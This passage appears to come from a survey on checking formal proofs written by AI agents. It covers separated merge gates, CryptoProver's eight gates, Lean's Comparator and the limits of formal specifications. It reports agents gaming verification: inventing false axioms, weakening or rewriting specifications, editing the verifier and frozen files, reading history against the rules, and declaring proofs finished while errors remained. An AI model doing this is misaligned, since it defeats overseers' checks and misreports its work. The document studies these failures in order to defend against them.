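Strelbytska and colleagues enforce the boundary within a single machine. They note that an autonomous agent normally has administrator rights and could merge its own work. In their setup, the proving agent, a reviewing agent and a set of scripts called the gatekeeper run under three separate Unix accounts, and only the gatekeeper can merge. The proving agent works on a development branch and requests a merge, which succeeds only if that exact commit has passed the mechanical checks and the reviewing agent has accepted it. The gatekeeper records each verdict in a signed log that the proving agent can read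 but not write. The proving agent can run a copy of Verus in its workspace for quick feedback, but the result does not count towards the merge.

### Weaker evidence, and proofs after the merge

A gate of this kind can require evidence other than a formal proof. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) defines "proof" as evidence that satisfies a gate under a stated trust model, and explicitly excludes program correctness from the definition. In the system it describes, an agent's claim that its work is tested or ready to merge has no effect until fresh evidence, tied to the current state of the source, supports it.

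Their experiment injected faults and counted how often a loop amplified work that passed the visible checks but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 cases with a simple loop and 2 of 1,800 with the gated one. A comparison using similar amounts of computation gave 14 against 2, which suggests that most of the benefit came from making the review binding rather than from adding a reviewer. The experiment covered 24 tasks and one family of models. Its gates reduced hidden failures, whereas a proof of functional correctness would rule out every violation of the contract it covers. A proof gate still needs the freshness rule, because a proof applies only to the version of the code that was checked.

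Don Syme's Lean Squad is an automated GitHub workflow that adds proofs to a repository on a schedule, but it does not require a proof before code is merged. Agents study the existing code, write specifications and prove theorems in Lean, with almost no human involvement. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports more than 1,200 theorems across three codebases, as well as real bugs in drone autopilot software.

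This arrangement suits existing code, because developers can keep working while the proofs accumulate. But a bug may already be in use by the time an agent finds it, and code without a proof stays in the repository. The number of theorems is also a poor measure of how much of the code's behaviour they cover, particularly when agents choose what to prove.

### One instruction from requirement to C++

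Fang and Xiong (2026) ran a loop of this kind on a whole program in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*. Their system, SPDDwL, had to write an interpreter that imitates a processor in software. The interpreter had to cover the 47 instructions in the base set of RISC-V, an open processor design. One of these instructions, JALR, jumps to an address computed from a register and saves the address to return to.

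An agent first turned the written requirement into a plan. The plan represents the machine as a record containing 32 registers, the program counter $pc$ (the address of the current instruction), the memory and a few other fields. JALR takes a destination register $rd$, a source register $rs1$ and a signed offset. Writing $x$ for the registers and a prime for values after the instruction, the plan requires

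$$
\begin{aligned}
pc' &= \text{clear}\big((x_{rs1} + \textit{offset}) \bmod 2^{32}\big) \\
x'_{rd} &= (pc + 4) \bmod 2^{32} \qquad \text{if } rd \ne 0,
\end{aligned}
$$

where "clear" sets the lowest bit to 0. Register 0 always holds zero, so a write to it has no effect. The plan also lists what must not change, namely the memory, every register other than $rd$, and the remaining fields. Without that requirement, an instruction could jump correctly and still corrupt the memory.

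Suppose $pc = 100$, the source register holds 203 and the offset is $-2$. The sum is 201, so the machine jumps to 200 and stores 104 in $rd$.

A coding agent then wrote the function in Rocq. In loose notation:

```
exec_JALR(s, rd, rs1, offset):
    link = (pc of s + 4) mod 2^32
    sum  = register rs1 of s + offset
    return s with register rd = link
             and pc = clear(sum mod 2^32)
```

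The function reads $rs1$ from the old state $s$, which matters if $rd$ and $rs1$ are the same register. A version that saved the return address first would then overwrite the jump address before reading it, and tests that always used two different registers would not expose the mistake.

A proving agent wrote the theorems and their proofs. One theorem requires the lowest bit of the new program counter to be 0 for every state, pair of registers and offset. The proof replaces `exec_JALR` with its definition, simplifies the result until only the new program counter is left, and applies an earlier lemma that "clear" always returns an even number. This theorem is weak by itself, since a function that always jumped to address 0 would satisfy it. The theorems for the two equations and the unchanged fields rule that function out.

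When Rocq rejects a proof, SPDDwL returns the error and the open goal to the agent. After a fixed number of failed repairs, the agent stops repairing the proof and compares the theorem, the function and the data types with the original requirement. It regenerates anything that doesn't match and starts a new proof. If that proof also fails, the system passes the goal to the user.

Once Rocq had accepted the individual instructions, the system combined them into a single function that runs whichever instruction comes next. It proved further theorems about this function, for example that there are always 32 registers. A separate tool then translated the Rocq functions into C++ and dropped the proofs. Fang and Xiong assume, but do not prove, that this step is correct.

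The run finished within its 30-minute limit, and nobody intervened after it started. It used Claude Opus 4.7 and about 21 million tokens. The agents wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of which were specifications and proofs. The tool produced 2,848 lines of C++ from the Rocq code. A further 88 lines of C++, which are unverified, handle input, output and the connection to the rest of the system. The interpreter passed all 265 tests that the model generated. Fang and Xiong also ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds in large numbers of varied inputs, for 12 hours. It tried 98.2 million inputs, and the interpreter never crashed or hung.

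The tests and the fuzzer help check the translation and the unverified C++, but they provide less evidence that the specifications are right. The model wrote both the theorems and the tests, so both could contain the same misreading of the manual, and a fuzzer that looks for crashes will not detect a wrong sum. SPDDwL also lets an agent regenerate a theorem that it considers unfaithful to the requirement. A project that used SPDDwL as a gate would need someone to approve the theorems and then freeze them.

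Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny instead of Rocq, under the same time limit. The agent wrote 2,070 lines but did not finish the verification. The solver's timeouts came with no useful explanation, so the agent kept trying different conditions and timing out again. Fang and Xiong conclude that Rocq's explicit goals suit agents better. This is plausible, but they compared only one run of each, and the difference may come more from the tools' messages than from the prover's design. Grieskamp and colleagues' agent, for example, recovered from a timeout when its verifier reported which definition the solver kept expanding.

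### Generated Java and three provers

Forge, a pipeline by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), lets the agent write Java, which is far more common in industry than Dafny or Rocq. The agent must keep to a restricted style so that fixed programs can translate its code into formal models. Dafny then checks the contract of each transition between the controller's modes. The model checker FDR4 looks for deadlocks and endless internal cycles, and Isabelle proves invariants and a further form of deadlock freedom. If any check fails, the pipeline traces the failure to the relevant lines of Java and adds a suggested repair to the agent's next prompt. The loop ends when every check passes or after a set number of versions.

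Wei and colleagues tested Forge on a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. They ran each case five times with Claude Opus 4.8. All 15 runs ended with code that passed every check, after two or three versions.

The provers found different faults. The chemical-detection robot has a final mode in which the generated Java did nothing. Dafny had no transition to check there and FDR4 found no deadlock, but Isabelle could not complete its proof because no operation covered the final mode. The agent added an operation that leaves the robot in that mode, and the proof succeeded. This repair mainly benefited the formal model, since the original behaviour was harmless in Java.

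To test whether the feedback mattered, Wei and colleagues also generated 30 programs in a single pass. None passed, but this is limited evidence for the value of feedback, because eleven did not compile and all ten programs for the ground robot contained the same clash with a reserved word. In a better comparison, the agent saw compilation and translation errors but not prover errors, and stopped once no visible errors remained. All 15 of those programs failed at least one prover. Eight failed only one (Dafny in six cases and Isabelle in two), so a gate without that prover would have accepted them.

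Forge's proofs are limited because fixed templates derive the Dafny contracts from the Java that the agent has just written. If the agent misreads a requirement and writes code that sends the robot to the wrong mode, the contract may contain the same mistake. The pipeline checks that each requirement has corresponding code, but that doesn't show that the code implements the requirement correctly.

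### Contract changes that people approve

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) describe how agents proved properties of existing C code in Rocq. The code came from liblzma, the compression library behind xz-utils. People kept control of the specifications by writing and reviewing the contracts and the mathematical models that the contracts refer to.

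Each proving agent may edit one proof file. It can add lemmas if it proves them, but it must not change a definition, a theorem statement or a contract, and it cannot commit. When it stops, a coordinating agent checks the file again and commits any valid progress. Visible placeholders mark the unfinished goals in the file, so a later agent can continue from there. The project counts a function as verified only when its proof has no placeholders left.

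The harness also uses hooks to keep agents from wasting time. One blocks a slow way of running Rocq. The team added another because agents sometimes blamed the tools when a proof timed out and looked for a way around the check. This hook reminds them that the problem is in the proof, and they then usually fix it with a more specific proof step.

If an agent cannot prove a goal as stated, it writes a report instead of changing the contract. In the report, the agent must explain why the goal does not follow, why the missing fact is still true of the C code, and exactly what change would fix the problem.

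Shlyakhtun and colleagues give an example from the code that reads compressed data in chunks. Some chunks need decompression by an inner decoder, while others only need copying. During setup, the decoder passes through a stage where it has received its output size but is not yet ready to run. The loop invariant allowed the decoder to be at this stage while the next step was to copy a chunk. The proof could not continue without excluding that combination.

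The agent worked out from the C code that the combination never occurs, because only the path for compressed chunks puts the decoder into that stage, and that path never selects copying as the next step. The agent proposed a stronger invariant to the person responsible for the specification, who approved it. Agents then had to prove the new condition at the nine places in the proof that establish the invariant. When the same gap appeared on another path, the team dealt with it the same way.

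The prover provided much of the protection for this change, because at least one of the nine proofs should have failed if the code did not satisfy the stronger invariant. Weakening a postcondition is more dangerous because it makes the function's own proof easier, and no other proof will fail unless a verified caller needs the part that was removed. Strengthening a precondition is dangerous for the same reasons if nobody has verified the callers.

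A project may be able to reserve human approval for the contracts that outside users rely on. The xv6 project lets its agents edit specifications. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* explains that the project does not fully trust most of these specifications, although they have to be right for the parts of the proof to fit together. The proofs on either side of an internal contract can expose some mistakes in it, but the outermost contract has no verified caller whose proof could do the same.

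### When the specification is false

An agent that has to prove a false statement can only use up its budget or look for a way to cheat. The loop therefore lets it report that the specification is false. Such a report should never cause a merge or an automatic change to the specification, because an agent could make the same claim to avoid a difficult proof.

A project first has to settle whether the specification or the code is wrong. Shlyakhtun and colleagues found that one permitted way of calling liblzma, with no input, makes the code add zero to a null pointer, which the C standard leaves undefined. The contract for the main decoding function excludes that call, so the theorem is true but guarantees nothing for a program that makes the call. A project in this position can repair the code or keep the exclusion, but if it keeps the exclusion, the function's users need to know about it.

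Strelbytska and colleagues have a second agent examine every claim that a property is false. In one run, the proving agent had to prove that a protocol for electing a leader among several computers never produces two leaders in the same term. It declared this false and supplied a ten-step counterexample with three computers. The reviewer retraced the steps and found that the first was impossible, because the action that starts an election required the set of messages in transit to equal two different sets at once.

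The reviewer rejected the claim, and the proving agent then proved the property. But the same kind of contradiction also prevented any computer from becoming a candidate when there were two or more. There were never two leaders because no election could take place, so the property was true of the protocol as written even though the specification was wrong. Finding these faults was the most useful result of the run, and a gate that recorded only "proved" would have missed them.

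A script could have rejected the counterexample without a second agent by checking whether the specification allowed each step. Projects can require a counterexample that passes this check, or a formal proof that the statement is false, before a person reviews the report. An agent may not be able to supply either, and Strelbytska and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot reliably distinguish a false statement from a true one that is too hard to prove. A report without such evidence should count as a failed attempt, and the code should not be committed until somebody has looked at it.

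If the specification turns out to be false, its owner should correct it in a separate change. The liblzma team's coordinating agent applies an approved correction in its own copy of the repository, rebuilds the project, assigns agents to repair any proofs that break, and opens a merge request. The original task can restart from the corrected specification once that request is merged.

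## Checks that the proof is genuine

When Verus accepts a file, it reports how many items it verified and "0 errors". If an agent wrote the file, that report does not show that the code meets its contract, because Verus, like every practical prover, lets an author declare a fact without proving it. As Strelbytska and colleagues explain, projects need such declarations to state what they trust about hardware, libraries and the environment, which lie outside the verified code. The declarations are also useful as placeholders, which let an author check the rest of a proof before finishing one lemma.

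Suppose a proof obligation has the form $P \Rightarrow Q$. If the author adds an assumption $A$, the prover only has to establish

$$P \wedge A \Rightarrow Q .$$

This is trivially true if $A$ is the same as $Q$, and it is true for every $Q$ if $A$ is false. An agent can get a similar result by strengthening $P$ or weakening $Q$. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), which describes how to train models to write Verus proofs, reports that changing the specification was the most common kind of cheating. In one example the model moved the postconditions into the precondition, which left $P \wedge Q \Rightarrow Q$. In all these cases the prover correctly accepts a statement that differs from the one the project wanted proved.

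Rewarding an agent for a passing result gives it a reason to take these shortcuts. The same paper found that smaller models were especially prone to them, and that a model trained without a filter for such proofs cheated more and more. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

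### The first CryptoProver campaign

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, by Sun, Fong and colleagues, describes a system called CryptoProver and the failures that shaped it. The researchers started with curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses and that other developers had already verified in Verus. Sun and colleagues kept the code, the specifications and the trusted axioms but replaced every proof with a placeholder, which left 1,178 proof obligations open. They then had an agent prove the library again.

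The agent was not allowed to change the specification it was proving, add axioms or break proofs in other modules. A mechanical check enforced the first rule, but the other two were only instructions in the prompt.

The campaign took 24 runs and 52.2 hours, and cost $1,452. Each of its 451 rounds was one call to the agent followed by the harness's checks. At the end, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the obligations in the library. A manual audit then found 11 proofs that rested on axioms the agent had invented. Another five proofs succeeded in their own modules but broke proofs elsewhere. Neither problem appeared in Verus's output for the individual modules, which the agent had treated as evidence of success.

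Ten of the 11 axioms were false for some inputs, and the other was true but unproved. Each made a claim about an output without connecting that output to the inputs. The most extreme had no precondition at all. It asserted that any string of bytes $b$ is the compressed form of any point $p$ on the curve:

$$\forall b, p: \quad b = \text{compress}(p).$$

For two different strings $b_1$ and $b_2$ and a single point $p$, the axiom gives $b_1 = \text{compress}(p) = b_2$, a contradiction from which a prover can derive anything. An axiom like this one can make every proof that depends on it worthless, so an error rate of eleven bad proofs out of more than a thousand can understate the damage.

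The agent did not need the invented axioms. When the researchers told it to prove the 11 statements as lemmas, exactly as written, it proved none of them. In a fresh session, the same model corrected the statements so that each output depended on the inputs, then proved all 11 for $45. Sun and colleagues blame long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading its own work, because every fabrication they traced came from one. That is plausible, but the statements changed along with the session, so the result doesn't show how much the fresh start helped.

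The rule with a mechanical check held in all 451 rounds, but the agent broke the other two, which had no such check. Sun and colleagues conclude that an agent can't be relied on to follow a rule unless a mechanical check enforces it.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on assignments that gave them an opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing somebody else's answer. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt lowered the average cheating score over ten categories from 47.4% to 2.8% for GPT-6 Astra and from 46.0% to 13.1% for Claude Fable 5.1, but only from 74.9% to 58.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A reminder to submit its own work raised Gemini's score to 79.6%. None of the categories involved program verification, so these rates don't carry over directly to proofs.

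Agents also disregard ordinary project instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the instructions that developers leave for agents in files such as AGENTS.md with 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 repositories. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but there was a sharp split between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they essentially never followed. Putting a rule in the prompt still makes sense because an agent that obeys it wastes fewer rounds, but the rule's presence there doesn't show that the agent obeyed it.

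### The eight gates

After the campaign, Sun and colleagues built a set of eight gates. Each one is a predicate that the harness computes from recorded evidence. Let $S_0$ be a snapshot of the repository at the start of the task, and let $S_{\text{pre}}$ and $S_{\text{post}}$ be its states before and after the current round. Let $t$ be the module to be proved, $E$ the set of files that the agent edited in the round, and $C$ the commands that it ran. The harness accepts the round only if

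$$\text{ok}(S_{\text{post}}, t) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{8} G_i(S_0, S_{\text{pre}}, S_{\text{post}}, t, E, C),$$

where $\text{ok}(S, f)$ means that Verus verifies $f$ in state $S$. The agent's own report is not an input to any of the predicates. The harness keeps $S_0$ out of the agent's reach, since an agent that could edit the snapshot could change both sides of a comparison. A module counts as finished only when it has no placeholders left apart from those that mark trusted axioms.

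| Gate | What must hold | False success it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| ADMIT-COUNT | The module has fewer placeholders after the round than before | The agent claims progress but has proved nothing |
| AXIOM-DRIFT | Every axiom name was already present in $S_0$ | A proof rests on an invented axiom |
| SPEC-DRIFT | The module's contracts and specification functions are byte-identical to those in $S_0$ | The agent proves an easier claim |
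| SIBLING-VERUS | Verus verifies every edited file and the wider area around the module | A proof works locally but breaks another module |
| TOOLING-DRIFT | The harness, the verifier's configuration and the agent's tools have the same hashes as before the round | An altered checker produces the green result |
| GIT-RECOVERY | No command read source code from version history | The agent copies an old proof and presents it as new |
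| FROZEN-EDIT | The agent edited no file that the task marks as frozen | The proof succeeds because a trusted definition changed |
| FORBIDDEN-CONSTRUCT | The number of constructs that assume a fact or skip a function's body has not increased | An obligation disappears without a proof, a placeholder or a new axiom |

Some of the gates depend on others. AXIOM-DRIFT compares only the names of axioms, so by itself it would miss a change to an existing axiom's statement. In the main experiments, FROZEN-EDIT rejects any such change because the files that contain axioms are frozen.

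GIT-RECOVERY protects the experiment more than the code. A proof copied from the project's history is as valid as a new one if Verus accepts it against the current code and contracts. The researchers had to exclude copied proofs because the history still contained the human proof and they wanted to measure what the agent could prove without it. An ordinary project could let its agents reuse old proofs.

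SIBLING-VERUS covers the files most likely to break, but CryptoProver still requires Verus to check the whole library at the end, because proofs that are acceptable separately can fail when combined. In one experiment, the researchers divided a file of 23 lemmas among parallel processes, which together proved 11. Verus rejected the combined file because the lemmas relied on one another in a circle and nothing showed that the chain of calls ever ended. Each proof had been acceptable on the assumption that the other lemmas held.

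If the agent invents an axiom, edits the tools or uses a forbidden construct, the harness ends the attempt and returns to the last state that passed every gate. If the agent changes the specification, edits a frozen file or reads the history, the harness restores the files and lets the agent continue, up to a limit. That round counts as a failure even if Verus reported success before the restoration, because the result applied to versions of the files that no longer exist.

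A low error count can also mislead. In one later run, Verus crashed before it printed its final summary, so it had listed only some of the errors. The harness now treats the count as unknown whenever the summary is missing.

### The later run and what it left trusted

The main experiment was harder because the agent had to write all the internal specifications as well as the proofs. The code, the public contracts and a trusted library of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms stayed fixed. With Claude Fable 5, CryptoProver finished in 11.4 hours at a cost of $466.99. In a fresh container, Verus reported 2,031 checks verified and no errors. No placeholders for unproved obligations remained, the executable code was unchanged, and all 48 axioms had been in the trusted library from the start. A second run with Claude Opus 4.8 also succeeded but took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55.

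In this experiment, the researchers at first froze each internal specification once the agent had written it. One attempt under that policy stopped with 47 obligations open, at least two of them impossible to prove because the agent's own specifications were false. One statement concerned arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, where $1$ and $p + 1$ represent the same number. It failed for $x = 0$, $y = p + 1$ because its precondition did not require the standard representative.

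Sun and colleagues then let the agent correct its internal specifications while the public contracts stayed fixed. This is safe, as it is in the xv6 project, because the public contracts hold only if every proof they depend on succeeds. The freeze therefore has to cover the public contracts and the definitions they use, but not every lemma in between.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same task and stated constraints, but without CryptoProver's driver, tools or gates. After 7.42 hours and $1,117.17, the agent said it had finished, but five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. Its last completed checks had covered only single modules, and it exited while a check of the whole library was still running. The agent also tried 38 times to look through the version history, and the sealed container blocked every attempt. This was a single run, and it lacked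 the driver and tools as well as the gates, so it does not isolate the gates' effect. It does show that a capable model can report a finished proof, sincerely or not, when a routine check would have found errors.

Some of the first configurations did not complete the verification, but their gates still caught the agent weakening a specification and editing the verifier. Later, Verus accepted the whole library after the agent had edited a frozen file. The harness reverted the edit, and in the next round the agent produced a version that passed without it.

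CryptoProver also verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher from RustCrypto, a widely used collection of cryptographic libraries. Nobody had formally verified this implementation before. The researchers wrote a formal version of the published standard, RFC 8439, and the agent produced the proofs in one round, which took 15 minutes and cost $4.14. Verus reported 13 verified items and no errors. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions that use a processor's vector instructions.

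For both libraries, the result depends on Verus and its solver, the contracts that people wrote, and the trusted library. It does not establish that the cryptography is secure, or that the code takes the same time whatever secret it processes. In the trusted library for curve25519-dalek, one helper lemma uses an assumption in place of a proof until Verus's standard library supports the fact it needs. The human proof and some of the agent's proofs call this lemma. The gates accept it because they compare the agent's work with the starting state, which already contained the assumption. Somebody therefore has to audit the baseline code before a project adopts such gates.

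Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their gates exclude only the failures they thought to encode. They developed the gates on curve25519-dalek itself, so the results may look better than they would on an unfamiliar library.

### Comparing statements and listing axioms

Some checks can give an exact answer because a program can compute everything they compare. The most important one tests whether the agent proved the original statement. CryptoProver compares the bytes of the specification. The checker in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* hashes the syntax tree of each function's specification, compares the hashes function by function, and fails the check if a function has disappeared. Strelbytska and colleagues' comparison also requires the executable code to stay the same, and lets the agent add lemmas and definitions but delete nothing.

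*ProsaBuddy* (2026), an assistant for Rocq proofs about real-time scheduling, is stricter. It compares the syntax trees of the original and submitted files and allows no change outside the proof, except for imports at the top of the file from two trusted libraries. The agent can read those libraries but cannot modify or recompile them.

A statement's meaning can change while its text stays the same if a definition it uses changes. The contract for finding the largest element $m$ of a list requires that $x \le m$ for every element $x$. If the agent could redefine $\le$ so that it always held, any $m$ would satisfy that half of the contract. Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources, therefore compares the statement together with all the declarations it uses. The project provides a trusted file containing the statement with a placeholder for the proof, and the agent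 supplies another file with the same statement and a complete proof. Comparator builds both in a sandbox, because Lean code can perform arbitrary actions while it compiles. It then checks that the statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

An allowlist of axioms is especially effective in Lean because it also catches placeholders. Lean converts every unfinished proof into a special axiom, and it can list every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through lemmas. The check marks in Lean's editor provide less assurance because they appear beside a theorem even if it uses a lemma whose proof is unfinished. According to Lean's manual, a theorem should depend only on three standard axioms of Lean's logic. One makes equivalent propositions equal, another allows a proof to pick an element of any non-empty type, and the third makes related elements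 equal when a type is divided into classes. Any other axiom indicates an unfinished proof, a custom axiom, or a calculation that Lean ran as compiled code outside the kernel.

In Verus, the gates described here search the source code for markers of assumptions instead. The search must cover every construct that can introduce an assumption, and a new version of the language could add one. *RAIN* compares the target statement and also rejects skipped proofs, which cause no error in Rocq, and new axioms anywhere in the repository, so an agent cannot hide an assumption in a file that would otherwise go unchecked.

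An exact check can still reject honest work. *ProsaBuddy* acknowledges that its audit may reject valid proofs, and nobody has yet verified the audit itself. Lean's compiled calculations are harder to judge. According to the manual, they are generally trustworthy inside certain well-tested tactics, but in general use they can produce an invalid proof if the compiled code and the kernel disagree. *Comparator* cannot check them. *Vero*'s allowlist rejected 368 outcomes, mostly because of such calculations, and some of the rejected outcomes were for true statements. A project has to decide in advance whether the convenience of these calculations is worth the extra trust, but a program can then apply that decision to every proof in the same way.

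These comparisons also depend on the statement being worth protecting. Freezing a statement before the proof achieves little if the same agent writes and proves it. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), a separate agent writes each statement before the proving agent sees it, so the proving agent cannot choose an easier one.

### Exclusions and assumptions that need judgement

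A program can find every function that an agent has excluded from proof, but it is much harder for it to decide whether an exclusion was legitimate. Suppose an agent adds a function that reads a hardware clock. Verus cannot verify the clock, so the function needs a marker that excludes it from proof, and the project has to state what it assumes about the function. If the agent put the same marker on a sorting routine, it would be excluding ordinary code that it should have proved. A gate that treats all new markers alike will either block both changes or accept both.

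The safest arrangement is to treat an exclusion like a change to a contract. The agent can request it and explain why the prover can't handle the code, and a person can approve it in a separate commit. The exclusion marker then becomes part of the baseline, so later changes can still be compared with it exactly. SPARK projects need a similar procedure for proof obligations that someone has suppressed with a written justification.

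Assumptions about a system's environment raise the same problem. Some of the properties that Strelbytska and colleagues prove require that something eventually happens, such as a group of computers electing a leader. Such a property is usually false without a fairness assumption, which is that any action that stays possible will eventually happen, because the system could otherwise do nothing forever. The original specification sometimes leaves such assumptions out, and a translator has to add them before the property can be proved. But assuming that a leader eventually emerges would also make the proof succeed, and the proof would then be worthless. Strelbytska and colleagues say that deciding which additions are acceptable remains a challenge. When they selected tasks for testing models, they avoided the difficulty by requiring the assumptions to match those in the original specification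 exactly.

Judgement is also needed when the agent has to supply a definition as well as a proof. *Comparator*'s documentation gives the example of a challenge to determine whether a conjecture is true or false. The solver must define a proposition and prove it equivalent to the conjecture. The intended proposition is simply "true" or "false", but a solver could use the conjecture itself, which makes the equivalence trivial. The statement would match, the axioms would be permitted and the kernel would accept the proof, but the solver would not have determined whether the conjecture is true. The documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a human one, for every solution of this kind. In a software project, the same concern applies to any agent-written definition used in a public contract.

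Language models can help with these decisions if their verdicts rest on evidence that a program can check. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which models fix real software issues and prove the fixes correct, uses mechanical checks such as running the Lean compiler. To check the specifications, it uses a panel of language models that look for correct code the specification would reject or incorrect code it would accept. The project can run any counterexample the models produce to confirm it, but the specification may still be wrong if they find none.

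## Which safety properties can be formalised

Freezing a specification protects a project only against the problems that the specification covers. For some safety properties, the prover can generate the specification automatically. Others require a model of an attacker, a network or a processor, and nobody has a formal definition of harm in general. The properties below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest, although difficult cases of one property can take more work than simple cases of a later one.

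### Run-time errors

Absence of run-time errors demands the least from the author, because the programming language already defines what counts as an error. Each time the code reads element $i$ of an array $a$, for example, the verifier has to prove

$$0 \le i < \text{length}(a)$$

for every state in which the program can reach that line. Nobody has to decide what the program is for.

Memory safety is valuable because memory-safety bugs account for 70% of all security vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*. The Rust compiler prevents most of these bugs without requiring the programmer to write a proof. Researchers have formally verified the rules that the compiler enforces, though not the compiler itself. Rust's rules are weaker than a proof in one respect. If ordinary Rust code uses an out-of-range index, the program stops instead of corrupting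 memory, whereas a proof in Verus shows that the bad index never occurs.

Such a proof assumes that callers satisfy the preconditions and that any unverified code the program calls meets its contract. It usually also assumes that the machine does not run out of memory.

### Functional correctness and round trips

For functional correctness, somebody has to write down what the code should compute. This is easiest when a published standard or a simpler program can serve as a model:

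$$\forall x.\; \text{pre}(x) \Rightarrow \text{code}(x) = \text{model}(x).$$

The ChaCha20 proof had this form, with a formal version of RFC 8439 as the model. In CompCert, a verified compiler for a large subset of C, the model is the meaning of the source program. If CompCert compiles a program whose behaviour the C standard defines, the machine code does only what the source permits. The theorem holds even if the source is flawed, so a security hole in it will still be there after compilation.

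When no convenient model exists, a project can sometimes specify two functions by their relationship. For a compression library, the obvious requirement is

$$\forall x.\; \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x .$$

A compressor is lossless if decompressing its output always returns the original input, which can be formalised as $\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x$ for every $x$. This statement doesn't mention the compressed format. It implies that two different inputs never compress to the same output, because if $\text{compress}(x) = \text{compress}(y)$, decompressing both sides gives $x = y$. EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, generates code for reading and writing binary data formats and proves a similar property about it.

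But the property is much weaker than it looks. A pair of functions that return their input unchanged satisfies it without compressing anything. It doesn't guarantee that other programs can read the files. Most importantly, it covers only files that `compress` produced, and an attacker can send `decompress` any file. A library that handles untrusted files therefore needs a separate proof that `decompress` has no run-time errors on any string of bytes.

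### Access control: the case of tenant isolation

Many business applications store the data of several customers, called tenants, in one database. A user must never receive another tenant's records. Let $u$ be a user, $q$ a request and $D$ the contents of the database. Then the requirement is

$$\forall u, q, D.\;\; \forall r \in \text{answer}(u, q, D).\;\; \text{tenant}(r) = \text{tenant}(u).$$

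In loose notation, a function that lists invoices could be

```
list_invoices(session, D):
    u = user_of(session)
    return every r in D.invoices where r.tenant = u.tenant
```

The proof is very short, because a record enters the result only if it passes the test, and the test is the property being proved. The benefit comes later, when dozens of functions read invoices and an agent adds another without the test. The prover will reject that function even if no reviewer notices the omission.

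A function that always returned an empty list would pass too, so the contract must also require a function to return every invoice of the user's tenant.

Both halves assume that `user_of` identifies the person making the request. If a thief steals Alice's session token, the application will send her invoices to the thief, and the theorem will still be true because $u$ is Alice's account. The theorem will also be true if Alice left the company last week but can still get its invoices because nobody has removed her from the tenant's list of members.

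The assumptions about the database are easier to overlook. The `tenant` field has to be right, because if an import job files one of Bob's invoices under Alice's tenant, Alice will see it. A project can prove that its own code never writes the wrong tenant, but an administrator with direct access to the database can still do so. The prover also can't check the database software, so it relies on a contract specifying that a query returns the rows it should. Finally, the theorem covers only the functions in the proof, so a search index, an error log or an unverified reporting tool may still expose the same records.

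An approach that takes less work is to put the rule into the types of the programming language. Brooks, in *Structural Backpressure Beats Smarter Agents*, points out that broken access control still ranks first in the OWASP Top 10, a list of the main security risks in web applications. Brooks writes the rules in Shen, a small typed language, and a code generator turns them into types for Go or TypeScript, so the agent needs no information about Shen. Building a value of the type "resource access" requires a value of the type "tenant access" and evidence that the tenant owns the resource. "Tenant access" in turn requires a logged-in user who belongs to the tenant. If a function takes a "resource access" value as an argument, code that calls it without one will not compile.

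This catches forgotten checks, which are probably the most common fault, with very little effort, but it is weaker than the proof. The rules that Brooks prints treat membership and ownership as true-or-false values that must be true. They don't connect those values to the database, so an agent could pass "true" without looking anything up. In a theorem prover, the contract can require the value to match the stored list of members.

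### Termination and limits on resources

A termination proof needs a quantity that shrinks, such as $n - i$ in the doubling loop. Dafny and Lean require one by default for most recursive functions, and an agent can often find it easily. A server is supposed to run forever, so the useful property to prove is that it finishes handling each request.

Termination alone permits a function that finishes after a thousand years. To limit the work, the author can add a counter $t$ that exists only for the proof, increase it by one on every pass, and prove an upper bound. In a binary search of a sorted list with $n$ elements, let $k$ be the number of elements still in question. A suitable invariant is

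$$k \cdot 2^t \le n .$$

Let $k$ be the number of elements a binary search has left to check after $t$ passes through a list of $n$ elements. The invariant $k \cdot 2^t \le n$ holds at the start, when $k = n$ and $t = 0$. Each pass at least halves $k$ and adds one to $t$, so $k \cdot 2^t$ never grows. The loop begins another pass only while $k \ge 1$, so $2^t \le n$ whenever a pass begins. The search therefore makes at most $\lfloor \log_2 n \rfloor + 1$ passes, or 20 for a million elements. A scan through the whole list satisfies the ordinary contract for searching but cannot meet this bound.

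Linux enforces a crude limit of this kind on eBPF programs, small programs that users load into the running kernel. Before a program may run, a checker must follow its possible paths to the end within a fixed number of instructions. Converting such bounds from steps to seconds requires a model of the processor, its caches and everything else running on the machine, which few projects have.

### Protocols and behaviour over time

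When several computers cooperate, the property usually concerns a whole sequence of states. Engineers at Amazon Web Services, MongoDB and elsewhere describe such systems in TLA+, a specification language based on temporal logic. Strelbytska and colleagues define its main operators. $\Box P$ means that $P$ is always true, $\Diamond P$ that it is true at some point, and

$$P \leadsto Q \;\equiv\; \Box(P \Rightarrow \Diamond Q)$$

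that whenever $P$ holds, $Q$ holds then or later. A TLA+ description of a system has the form

$$\textit{Init} \;\wedge\; \Box[\textit{Next}]_{\textit{vars}} \;\wedge\; F .$$

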